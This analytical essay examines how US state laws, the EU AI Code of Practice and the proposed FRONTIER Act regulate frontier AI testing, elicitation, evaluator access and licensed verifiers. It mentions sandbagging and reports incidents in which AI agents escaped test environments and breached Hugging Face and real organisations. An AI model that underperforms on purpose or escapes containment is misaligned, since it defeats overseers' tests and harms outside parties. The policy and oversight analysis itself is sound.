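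The study is still encouraging for planning laws, because some of the states, including Massachusetts, did not require plants to carry out their plans. A factory that looks for ways to waste less solvent can often buy less too, so it has its own reasons to act on its plan. AI developers sometimes have similar reasons to act on evaluation plans, as when a test reveals a flaw that would have embarrassed the company after launch. But better elicitation will also uncover abilities that require expensive safeguards or a delayed release, and Coglianese and Lazer doubt that firms will take such costly steps without enforcement.

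### The case for these laws

Supporters can point out that stronger measures failed. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and New York's ban on dangerous releases was dropped in negotiations with Hochul. Congress had passed nothing comparable, and the Springfield Business Journal quotes Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, blaming special interests that profit from having no regulation. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state House, told the Daily Herald that governments had responded to cars, electricity and air travel by building safeguards rather than banning them or doing nothing. A modest duty that companies accept may also give officials the experience they need to write a better one.

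The laws also make broken promises easier to discover. The Midas Project could build its complaint by comparing two OpenAI documents, and under SB 53 the apparent mismatch between them became a possible legal violation. Employees benefit even more. California and Illinois protect staff who work on serious risks if they report a violation to the authorities, and require large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. An engineer who thinks three attempts are too few has evidence of a breach if the framework promises ten, where otherwise she would have only a professional disagreement with her managers.

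Industry critics worry about a patchwork of state laws, which Congress could resolve by overriding them. For now the statutes are so similar that one well-written framework could probably satisfy all three. A more serious problem is that the statutes reward vagueness. A state can fine a developer that promises ten attempts and runs three, but would struggle to fine one that promised "appropriate" testing and ran one, so a cautious lawyer would advise removing the numbers. New York's new office will be in the best position to counteract this when the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It could do so by deciding that a framework without numbers does not describe anything "in detail".

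## The EU Code of Practice: minimum standards for tests without a prescribed method

Unlike the American states, the European Union sets standards for how well developers test their models. For instance, a developer that follows the EU's code must try at least as hard to bring out a dangerous ability as the people likely to misuse it would, but the developer chooses the tasks, the harness and the number of attempts.

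### From Article 55 to the Code

The strictest rules for models in the EU's AI Act apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced abilities. The Act presumes that every model above its computation threshold poses such a risk. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft.

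Experts have not yet agreed on standardised protocols for most of these risks. Until European standards exist, a developer can rely on a code of practice to show that it complies with Article 55. The Commission published the code in July 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

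Following the Code helps a developer show that it complies with the Act. But Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, the independent experts who led the drafting, write in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Departing from the Code does not by itself prove a breach of the Act either. Suppose the developer in the invented cyber plan promises ten attempts in its framework and runs three. It has broken its commitment under the Code to carry out its framework, but the Commission fines breaches of the Act, not of the Code. The developer could argue that three attempts were enough to satisfy Article 55, though it would have to explain why it had earlier thought ten were necessary.

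The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, whereas California's limit is $1 million per violation. For models on the market before August 2025, full enforcement starts in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

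### What the AI Office receives, and when

A developer can release a model without the AI Office's consent. It has to send documents to the office, but it can send most of the information about its tests after the release.

| Document | Deadline under the Code | What it contains about testing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework | The company approves it at least two weeks before release and sends it within five business days of approving it | Levels of risk, the safeguards each level requires, and the points at which the developer will run extra tests |
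| Model Report | Day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith | Results, tasks, scoring, elicitation, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation |
| Updated Model Report | Normally every six months for the developer's most capable models, and sooner if the case for the model's safety weakens | The same, with a list of changes |
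| Serious incident report | Between 2 and 15 days after the developer learns that its model was involved, depending on the harm | The chain of events and the developer's response |

A developer that delays its Model Report must immediately send an interim version that justifies the release. The interim version doesn't have to include the full test results, so the AI Office might not learn how many attempts the developer made until three weeks after the release.

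These documents also specify less in advance than the invented evaluation plan does. Before release, the framework must cover the risk and the decision rule, and define measurable levels of risk in terms of the model's abilities. But the Code requires only a "high-level description" of the assessment process at this stage. The developer reports the tasks, harness and attempts afterwards, in the Model Report. The developer could therefore choose the number of attempts after seeing early scores, which a plan written in advance is supposed to prevent.

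The FAA can reject a certification plan, but the AI Office can't simply reject an inadequate framework or Model Report. It can request more information and, if the answers are insufficient, conduct its own evaluation of the model under Article 92. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer to comply with its duties, add safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model. Article 101 allows it to fine a developer that infringes the Act, refuses access to a model or gives misleading information.

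Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission must give a developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures sooner, including keeping a model off the market. For this it needs only a preliminary finding of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This power is the closest the EU comes to an approval regime, but developers can still release a model without approval unless the Commission intervenes.

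### What Appendix 3 fixes and what it leaves open

Appendix 3 of the chapter contains most of the standards for evaluations. They apply to the full assessment a developer does before releasing a model. The developer can use lighter tests at other times.

| Subject | What the Code fixes | What the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rigour | Results must be accurate, informative about behaviour outside the test, and reproducible | Tasks, sample sizes and statistical methods |
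| Elicitation | At least state of the art, and at least equal to what likely misusers could do | Who the likely misusers are, and the prompts, tools and number of attempts |
| Safeguards | Tests of whether they withstand attack, in proportion to how much the developer relies on them | Which attacks to try |
| Staff | Technical skill combined with knowledge of the particular risk | Whom to appoint; the listed qualifications, such as a PhD or three years' relevant work, are only indicative |
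| Time | Enough to design, run and analyse the tests | The number of days, though the Code calls 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods |
| Access | Adequate access for the testers | How much of the model's internal workings they can examine |
| Outside evaluators | Required, with two exceptions | Which qualified evaluators to use |

Most of these are minimum quality standards, stated as principles rather than numbers. The Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research and practice, and places it above "best practice", the method developers generally accept as best. The standard therefore rises as methods improve, without amendments to the Code, whereas a fixed number, such as a minimum of ten attempts, would go out of date.

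The AI Office may struggle to show that a developer has fallen behind the forefront, because the companies hold much of the relevant knowledge. The Code helps a little by requiring developers to justify their choice of methods on request.

The rule on elicitation is the most demanding. Testers must be at least as good at eliciting the model's capabilities as the misusers in the developer's own risk scenarios. They must also give the model tools like those its users will have, and use techniques that reduce the chance of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

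How much this requires depends on who the misuser is. As an invented example, suppose one attempt at a hacking task costs €50 and the model succeeds 1 percent of the time. With ten attempts per task, its chance of solving each task at least once would be 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or just under 10 percent, so it would solve about 4 of the 40 tasks in the cyber plan. A criminal group with €1 million could afford 500 attempts per task, raising the chance to 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 99 percent, and the model would solve nearly all of them.

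A real intruder could rarely fail 499 times without being noticed, so 500 attempts may be too many. But a developer whose scenario assumes a lone amateur could stop at ten attempts, release the model and claim to have met the standard. The Code is more precise about attackers who might steal the model. It describes outside criminal groups as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. It gives no such figures for people who might misuse the model, though the same description could serve as a minimum for elicitation.

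Of the Code's standards, reproducibility comes closest to requiring comparable results. The Code defines it as getting consistent results with the same data, code and conditions, and suggests that a developer could demonstrate it by giving the AI Office its test data, code and elicitation techniques. The office could then run one developer's test on another's model. However, two reproducible tests can still differ in difficulty, like the two question banks in the Chinese example, and developers elicit their models' abilities in different ways.

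The five random samples in a Model Report help the office check individual tests. If a software fault spoiled 10 percent of the attempts, five samples would include at least one spoiled attempt about 41 percent of the time (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.41). The office can ask for more samples, but it needs a reason to suspect a problem and staff to read them.

Outside evaluators could also find such faults. The Code requires them to have no financial or management dependence on the developer. A developer can proceed without them if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code doesn't specify how large that allowance should be, so a shortage of evaluators might have little effect on the decision.

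### The exemption for "similarly safe" models

The other exception to outside evaluation is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The exception applies separately to each risk. Under it, the developer also doesn't have to give outside evaluators access after the release. If the model is similarly safe for every risk, the developer doesn't have to produce a routine six-monthly report either.

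Appendix 2 sets out the conditions. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication or have gone through the full assessment, and the developer must know enough about its design and safeguards. The new model then has to satisfy three tests:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. On benchmarks of general and risk-specific abilities, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor improvements that don't materially increase the risk.
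3. The developer knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

The exemption makes sense for a cheaper version of an existing model, because repeating every test would add little information. It should rarely apply to new flagship models, which companies usually release because they score higher.

The exemption depends on comparing two models, which can go wrong even within one company. As with retraining under a change plan, the developer has to run both models in the same harness, or equal scores could hide an increase in ability. This is easier to check than a comparison between companies because the Code generally requires access to the reference model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model.

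Chance can also make two models' scores differ. For two models that each solve about 30 percent of tasks, the 95 percent margin on the difference between their scores is roughly 1.96 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7/*n*), where *n* is the number of tasks each one attempts. With 40 tasks, the margin is 20 percentage points, or 8 tasks. To reduce it to 2 points, the developer would need about 4,000 tasks. Fewer are needed if both models attempt the same tasks, because some tasks are hard for every model. Still, a short benchmark can't show that two models differ by only a "negligible" amount. The Code requires a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement errors, but it doesn't specify how wide.

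Small increases could also build up. A similarly safe model that has been through its own assessment seems to qualify as the reference for the next one. In the FDA's monitor example, the maker has to compare every new version with the original device. Appendix 2 has no such rule, so a developer might make several "minor" increases without outside evaluation, even if together they would have required it.

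### The dispute over access

An outside evaluator can test a model by sending it questions through an application programming interface (API), the channel that customers' software uses. This is called black-box access because the evaluator sees only the answers. Deeper access might include the model's written reasoning, a version without safeguards, or the parameters and internal calculations.

The Code requires "adequate" access and lists several of these deeper forms, but only "as appropriate". The developer decides what is appropriate in the first instance, and it has commercial reasons to be cautious. Charnock and co-authors (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, try to make the term more precise. They distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed for testing, and they describe three levels:

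- Level 1 is black-box access with minimal information.
- Level 2 is partial access to the model's internal workings, called grey-box access, with substantial information.
- Level 3 is full, or white-box, access with comprehensive information.

Evaluators could use these levels to report what kind of access a result was based on. A finding that a model is safe means less if the evaluator had Level 1 access for three days than if it had Level 3 access for a month. Regulators could also use the levels to turn "appropriate" into a minimum standard, for example by requiring Level 2 access for cyber risks.

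Evaluators want deeper access mainly because black-box tests can miss dangerous abilities. Uuk (2026) argues in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that API tests alone can't reveal some systemic risks. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, cites METR's 2025 tests of OpenAI's o3 model. METR, an evaluation organisation, warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it lacked information it needed to interpret the results.

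But every additional person with access to a model's parameters is another way someone could steal them. The Code tells developers to consider this risk when they grant deeper access. Charnock and co-authors accept that wider access creates security problems and requires more skilled staff, but think technical measures and safeguards from other industries could probably deal with both. For example, a developer could let evaluators inspect the model only on the developer's premises. Illinois will let developers set the same condition for auditors who inspect confidential documents.

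The Commission has settled the question for its own evaluations. It published a draft procedural regulation in March 2026 and took comments until April 9, as the law firm CMS (2026) noted. It adopted the final version on July 20, and the regulation took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", but here the Commission decides what that means. It can demand the model's parameters, its source code and every level of access the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the company can't learn the test and adapt the model to it.

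Uuk welcomed the draft's access powers but wanted several additions. As he asked, the final version requires the Commission's outside experts to declare their interests and lets the Commission end an expert's appointment if serious doubts arise about their independence. It doesn't include his proposals to set evaluation periods according to a model's complexity and to publish summaries of the results. It also doesn't mention access to versions without safeguards, which he wanted made explicit, although the power to demand employee-level access probably covers any version that the developer's staff can use.

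None of this applies to the evaluators a developer hires under the Code. A hired evaluator could therefore test a model superficially before release, and the Commission could test the same model much more deeply months later. The Commission may also find its legal power difficult to use. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, the EU needed months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after US export-control orders, and an EU official conceded that this could happen again.

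### Industry's objections to detailed rules

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, saying it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed, but warned that slow approvals and requirements that exposed trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe.

The complaints about uncertainty and about excessive detail are in tension, because the drafters used uncertain words such as "appropriate" and "adequate" to avoid precise rules. A developer that wants both certainty and freedom could ask the AI Office to publish examples of methods it will accept while still allowing others, as the FAA does in its advisory circulars.

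The objection that the rules go beyond the Act is harder to dismiss. Article 55 requires evaluation but doesn't mention outside evaluators, whereas the Code makes using them the normal practice. A developer that disagrees can choose not to sign, but it then has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate, and the Commission will probably compare them with the Code. The drafters also allow for alternatives that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently.

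In a statement published with the chapter, its chairs said they had assumed it would cover only 5 to 15 developers. They warned that the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations could soon cover hundreds of models, and urged the Commission to change it. Rules written for the largest laboratories would be a much heavier burden on a small firm whose model was no longer near the frontier.

### The tests that reached real systems

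In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. More than 700 agents took part, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Help Net Security reports that a misconfiguration had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. In October, EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators in an address to the EU's scientific panel, according to Punto Informatico.

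In these cases the evaluation itself caused harm. Appendix 3 has no rule on containment, the measures that keep a model under test away from real systems. Several of its standards make containment more important, because they require a developer to bring out the model's full ability, often with its safeguards removed, and to give it realistic tools. A team that follows Appendix 3 carefully could therefore run a more dangerous test than a careless team would.

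Other parts of the chapter come close to the problem without solving it.

| Rule in the Code | Would it have covered the incidents? |
|---|---|
| Sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, to stop a model from copying itself out | Only partly, because the aim is to keep the model's parameters from leaving, and an agent can attack another company while its parameters stay where they are |
| Security measures for evaluations that use deeper access | Only partly, because they protect the model from theft, not other people from the model |
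| No further development unless the systemic risks are acceptable | Possibly, if "development" includes testing and the developer had foreseen an escape |
| Reports of serious cybersecurity breaches within five days | Yes, but only after the harm, and only once the developer knows its model was involved |
| Reassessment of the framework after a serious incident | Yes, if the incident suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable, but again only afterwards |

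The invented cyber plan has the same gap. Its five lines specify that the model runs with its safeguards off and has a command line, but not what stops it from reaching a real network. It needs a sixth line, such as: "The test network has no connection to the internet. A team that did not build the network checks this before each run, and staff stop the run if the model contacts any outside system."

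A content requirement alone would probably not have prevented the Anthropic breaches. The environments were already supposed to be isolated, so a plan could have described the isolation without revealing the misconfiguration. An independent check before each run would have been more likely to find the mistake. For agents that break out of a correctly configured environment, as OpenAI's did, constant monitoring with a clear rule for stopping the test is probably the more useful minimum.

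Some abilities are hard to test without the internet. An agent that researches a target online may do much worse on a closed network, so a completely isolated test could underrate it. The Code's standard for rigour requires results that are informative about the outside world, so a sensible containment rule would have to permit some connections. It might, for instance, let a model read copies of websites but not send anything to them. It would also have to bind outside evaluators, since Virkkunen's list of incidents included theirs.

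### Whether the Act covers testing at all

Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, its lead negotiator on the Act, say this leaves Europeans unprotected during testing. The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Act can be enforced from the testing phase onwards if a developer suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market.

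A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico took a slightly narrower position, saying that the Commission won't apply the rules to testing as such, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. On this view, a developer with poor containment doesn't break any rules until a model escapes.

The Commission can cite Article 55, which requires developers to assess systemic risks that may arise from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Its critics can reply that Article 55 doesn't override the Act's general exclusion for activity before a model is on the market. The Act does cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory and fits an escape poorly. The critics' case is weaker if the model under test was already on the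 market.

A court may eventually have to decide. Until then, the Commission has a stronger basis for enforcing the duty to report incidents than for punishing a badly contained test of an unreleased model.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to August 29. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. Another set, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data.

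The requests may have been less forceful than they sound. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq says a company need not answer a simple request about an AI system, although it can be fined for a misleading reply, but it describes requests to model developers as legally binding. Virkkunen says the leading companies all replied, so the distinction has not mattered so far.

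In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the escaped agents. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, Virkkunen later told Portuguese journalists that on November 6 the office had sent the two companies specific questions about the incidents. It asked how many had occurred, which were in Europe, which models were responsible and how the companies had changed their practices. Her account suggests that the August questions were more general.

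Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. This seriously weakens the reporting rule, because the five-day deadline starts only when the developer learns that its model was involved. A developer that monitors its tests badly will therefore have less to report.

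As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any fine or formal proceedings against a model developer under the Act. The July incidents could make an awkward first case because they happened before the Commission's power to impose fines took effect on August 2. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year. He thought an order to stop using a system until the company could prove compliance might hurt more than a fine.

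The AI Office has about 125 staff for all its work. The chairs of the safety chapter had called for 200 people to implement the Act, including 100 in the AI safety unit. Staff size matters more under the Code than it would under a list of numerical pass marks. Any official can compare a score with a pass mark, but judging whether a developer elicited a model's capabilities as well as a well-funded criminal group could takes people who could do the elicitation themselves.

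## The FRONTIER Act and rival bills in the US Congress

A bill in the US House of Representatives would give private companies much of the work that the AI Office's small staff handles in the EU. The government would license these companies to judge whether the largest developers manage catastrophic risks well enough. To get a licence, a company would have to submit a plan of its tests and methods, and it could lose the licence if it departed from that plan.

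Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the bill grew out of a 269-page draft on AI policy, which the two had published in June and then divided into parts.

### Whom the bill covers

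The bill sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an auditor every year |
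| Very large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

The bill's spending test covers some laboratories that the state laws miss. A company that spends billions of dollars on AI but has only $60 million in annual revenue would need a framework under the bill, while the state laws require one only from companies with more than $500 million. The bill would still not cover a laboratory with no revenue.

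The definition of catastrophic risk closely follows the state laws and sets the same minimum amount of harm. It adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the list of dangers, so a model that gave a criminal such help could meet the definition even if the criminal directed every step. The break-in at a mid-sized company in the hypothetical cyber plan would usually still cause too little harm to qualify.

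### Content requirements or quality floors?

Section 3 of the bill orders a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to issue regulations setting "minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks" within 180 days. Section 4 gives large developers a year to write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must include "information relating to how" the developer handles nine subjects, which largely match the ten in the state laws. The nine include risk thresholds, tests against those thresholds, and decisions on release and internal use, but not elicitation, the harness or the number of attempts.

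Section 4 therefore contains only content requirements, but the regulations might add quality floors. Section 3 requires them to address the nine subjects "at a minimum", which suggests that they can go further. A rule such as "at least ten attempts per task, with safeguards off" is also a minimum requirement in the ordinary sense.

A developer could reply that the regulations can only specify what information a framework must give about the nine subjects. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* supports this argument by calling the Under Secretary's rulemaking power "narrow". A court would have to decide the question itself rather than defer to the Under Secretary, because the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies on unclear statutes in 2024. On balance, the wording seems to allow quality floors, but a regulator that wrote demanding ones should expect a lawsuit.

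The bill also has a gap between the regulations and the penalties. According to Trahan's office, a framework must conform to the minimum requirements in the regulations. But section 4 lists what a framework must satisfy without mentioning the regulations, and the penalties apply to violations of section 4. Suppose the regulations required ten attempts, and a developer published a framework that promised one and then followed it. If the government tried to fine the developer for an inadequate framework, the developer would argue that it had done everything section 4 requires. Congress could close the gap by adding a few words to section 4.

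The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day that a violation continues counts separately, so a 30-day breach could cost $30 million. As under the state laws, a developer could avoid a breach by changing its framework first and publishing a justification within 30 days.

The bill is weaker than the state laws in one respect. The state laws' ban on misleading statements could apply to a developer that tested its model carelessly and then announced that it was safe. The bill only forbids a developer from making statements in its transparency report that it knows are inaccurate, so a careless developer that believed its own results would not violate it.

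### Auditors and verifiers

Large developers would have to hire an auditor every year, under terms almost identical to those in Illinois. Very large developers would also need an independent verification organisation. An auditor only checks whether a developer followed its framework, but a verifier judges whether the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". None of the three state laws on frameworks requires anybody outside the company to make this judgement.

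The verifier would be the one with the binding evaluation plan. To get a licence, it must submit a plan that covers:

- the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it will use
- how it will recommend corrections and check that the developer makes them
- how it will keep its methods up to date
- its subcontractors, and the qualifications of everyone who will do the work.

The Under Secretary may license the verifier only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses achieve acceptable risk mitigation. No plan could meet the second requirement if it were read literally, because a verifier can't make a developer fix anything. The Under Secretary would presumably ask instead whether the plan is good enough to reveal a model whose risk mitigation is unacceptable.

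### One verifier from application to revocation

Northgate is a hypothetical company that wants to become a verifier. To test for cyber risks, it plans to use 50 simulated company networks, which it keeps secret from developers. It will run each model with safeguards off, allow 20 attempts per task and count the tasks the model solves at least once. Every six months it will replace tasks that have become too easy.

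The Under Secretary consults a panel of cyber experts, as the bill allows. The panel approves of the tests but thinks six months is too long between updates. Because every element has to be adequate, this one weakness blocks the licence. Northgate then promises updates every three months and gets the licence.

A very large developer then hires Northgate. The bill requires Northgate to report at least every six months and to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so that the developer can't negotiate over the findings before officials see them. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond to any recommendations, and Northgate then has seven days to say whether it considers the response adequate.

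Before its second report, Northgate loses several engineers and runs five attempts per task instead of 20. If the model has a 10 percent chance of solving any task on a single attempt, it would solve about 44 of the 50 tasks with 20 attempts per task, since 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup> is 88 percent. With five attempts, it would solve only about 20 tasks. The report has to describe Northgate's methods, so officials can see the change.

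The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence after finding that it departed from its plan in a way that "materially impairs" its work. Missing more than half of what the model can do would surely meet that standard, but running 18 attempts instead of 20 would not, because the model would still be expected to solve more than 42 tasks. In this example, Northgate repeats the test with all 20 attempts before anyone relies on the report, and the Under Secretary lets it keep its licence.

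A year later, new models solve all 50 tasks. Northgate has replaced a few tasks every quarter, as it promised, but its test can no longer distinguish a capable model from an extremely dangerous one. The bill also requires a verifier's licence to be revoked when technology makes its methods obsolete, so Northgate loses its licence even though it followed its plan.

This combination would put pressure on verifiers to keep improving their tests, unlike a fixed pass mark or a developer's own framework. Verifiers would risk becoming obsolete if they kept their old methods, but they would risk departing from their plans if they adopted new ones. The plan's section on updates should resolve this, much as a change plan does for a medical device. But the bill leaves open whether a verifier needs approval for each new method, and the regulations would have to settle that.

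A verifier must also lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to fall short, unless it identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This gives Northgate a reason to report every weakness it finds, but it also has a commercial reason not to, because the developer chooses and pays it.

The threat of revocation has to be the main check on licensed verifiers, because the bill protects them from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim could sue only over a death or serious physical injury, and would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that the verifier's wilful misconduct caused it. Without some protection, few firms would risk verifying a product that might cause billions of dollars in damage. But an official might hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three verifiers existed, since the bill gives developers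 no grace period to find a new one. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether there are enough verifiers.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, "taking into consideration the probability and magnitude" of both. The natural way to apply this test is to multiply the probability of each outcome by its size. A 1 percent yearly chance of a disaster costing $500 billion is an expected loss of $5 billion a year, so a model with expected benefits of $10 billion a year would pass.

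Two competent verifiers could easily reach opposite findings. In the invented example below, a model has a 2 percent chance of solving any of Northgate's 50 tasks on one attempt. A rival, Eastlake, uses the same tasks but believes real attackers would try many more times.

| | Northgate | Eastlake |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per task | 20 | 200 |
| Expected number of tasks solved | 17 | 49 |
| Estimated yearly chance of an attack costing $100 billion | 2% | 20% |
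| Expected yearly loss | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected yearly benefits | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Finding | Acceptable | Not acceptable |

Estimating the chance of an attack from the tasks a model solves is mostly a matter of judgement, so the verifiers might disagree even if they ran identical tests. They could also disagree about benefits. Suppose both put the expected loss at $5 billion. Northgate might count the model's full value to its users, $10 billion, and pass it, while Eastlake might count only the improvement over models already on sale, $3 billion, and fail it. The bill doesn't specify whose benefits count, over what period, or compared with what.

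The Under Secretary could license both verifiers, because the licensing test applies to each plan separately. A developer that knew both verifiers' methods would naturally hire Northgate.

The bill gives the Under Secretary two ways to deal with this. The regulations on verifiers must include "minimum requirements for assessments", which could specify a minimum number of attempts or a common way of counting benefits. This provision is a firmer basis for minimum quality standards than the section on developers' frameworks, because it covers how verifiers work and not just what a document contains. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" a finding. Having Eastlake repeat Northgate's assessment would show how much the choice of verifier affects the result.

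Even if verifiers agreed perfectly, requiring only that benefits outweigh risks would be a flawed standard. A 1 percent yearly chance of an incident that kills 100,000 people means 1,000 expected deaths a year. At about $13 million per life, roughly the figure the US Transportation Department uses to evaluate safety rules, that is a loss of $13 billion a year. A model worth $20 billion a year would pass, even without a $10 million safeguard that would halve the danger. The standard would also allow more valuable models to be more dangerous, and the people at risk may not be those who benefit.

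Defenders could answer that no useful technology is free of risk and that drug regulators also weigh benefits against harms. A fixed limit on risk would apply equally to a model that speeds up medical research and one that writes advertisements. But drug regulators have trial data on both benefits and harms, while a verifier would have to guess the probability of an event that has never happened, and a small change in the guess could reverse its finding.

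### What verifiers would need

A verifier could ask for access to any unredacted materials, records, staff and "systems" it reasonably needs. The bill doesn't explicitly mention model parameters or versions without safeguards, so a developer might dispute a request for them. But the developer's security rules must be narrowly tailored, and the verifier must describe any material limits on its access in its report.

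Some AI companies have offered outsiders more continuous access than this. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that all frontier companies give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". According to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, Anthropic planned to provide desks, access badges and company laptops, and Sam Altman quickly committed OpenAI to embedded evaluators too.

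Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as embedding evaluators in the laboratories. The bill requires "ongoing assessment" with access on request, which a verifier could do from its own offices. The difference matters for evaluation plans because an evaluator who works alongside the engineers may notice when they cut the number of attempts after seeing an early score, while one who visits twice a year will notice only if the records show it.

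The bill doesn't require developers to keep such records during testing. Verifiers and very large developers must keep each assessment report and its supporting materials for five years, but this covers only what the verifier collected. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that, without records made at the time and truly independent verification, oversight begins too late. New York's original bill had a similar record-keeping requirement, but legislators dropped it.

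Employees could fill some of the gaps by reporting problems. The June draft included whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but H.R. 9925 has none. Its sponsors may have intended to put these protections in one of the other bills.

Embedded evaluators may also grow too close to the company they work in. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, co-wrote a paper in September that warned of capture and "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from new competitors. The paper also noted that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act. That doesn't show the bill is weak, but a large company can afford verification more easily than a new rival can. The tiers partly address this concern, since only developers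 that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years would need a verifier.

### What happens after a bad report

Bogen told an interviewer that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The FRONTIER Act has few such tools for ordinary failures. If Eastlake finds a model's safeguards inadequate, the developer must describe what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations. It can be fined for not replying or for lying in its report to the government, but the bill doesn't clearly require it to carry out the recommendations. The developer must also publish a redacted copy of Eastlake's report, so customers and journalists might apply some pressure.

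The government's powers are much stronger if the danger is imminent. A verifier that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of the model. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and a final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed. Breaking either order can cost $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully faces up to ten years in prison.

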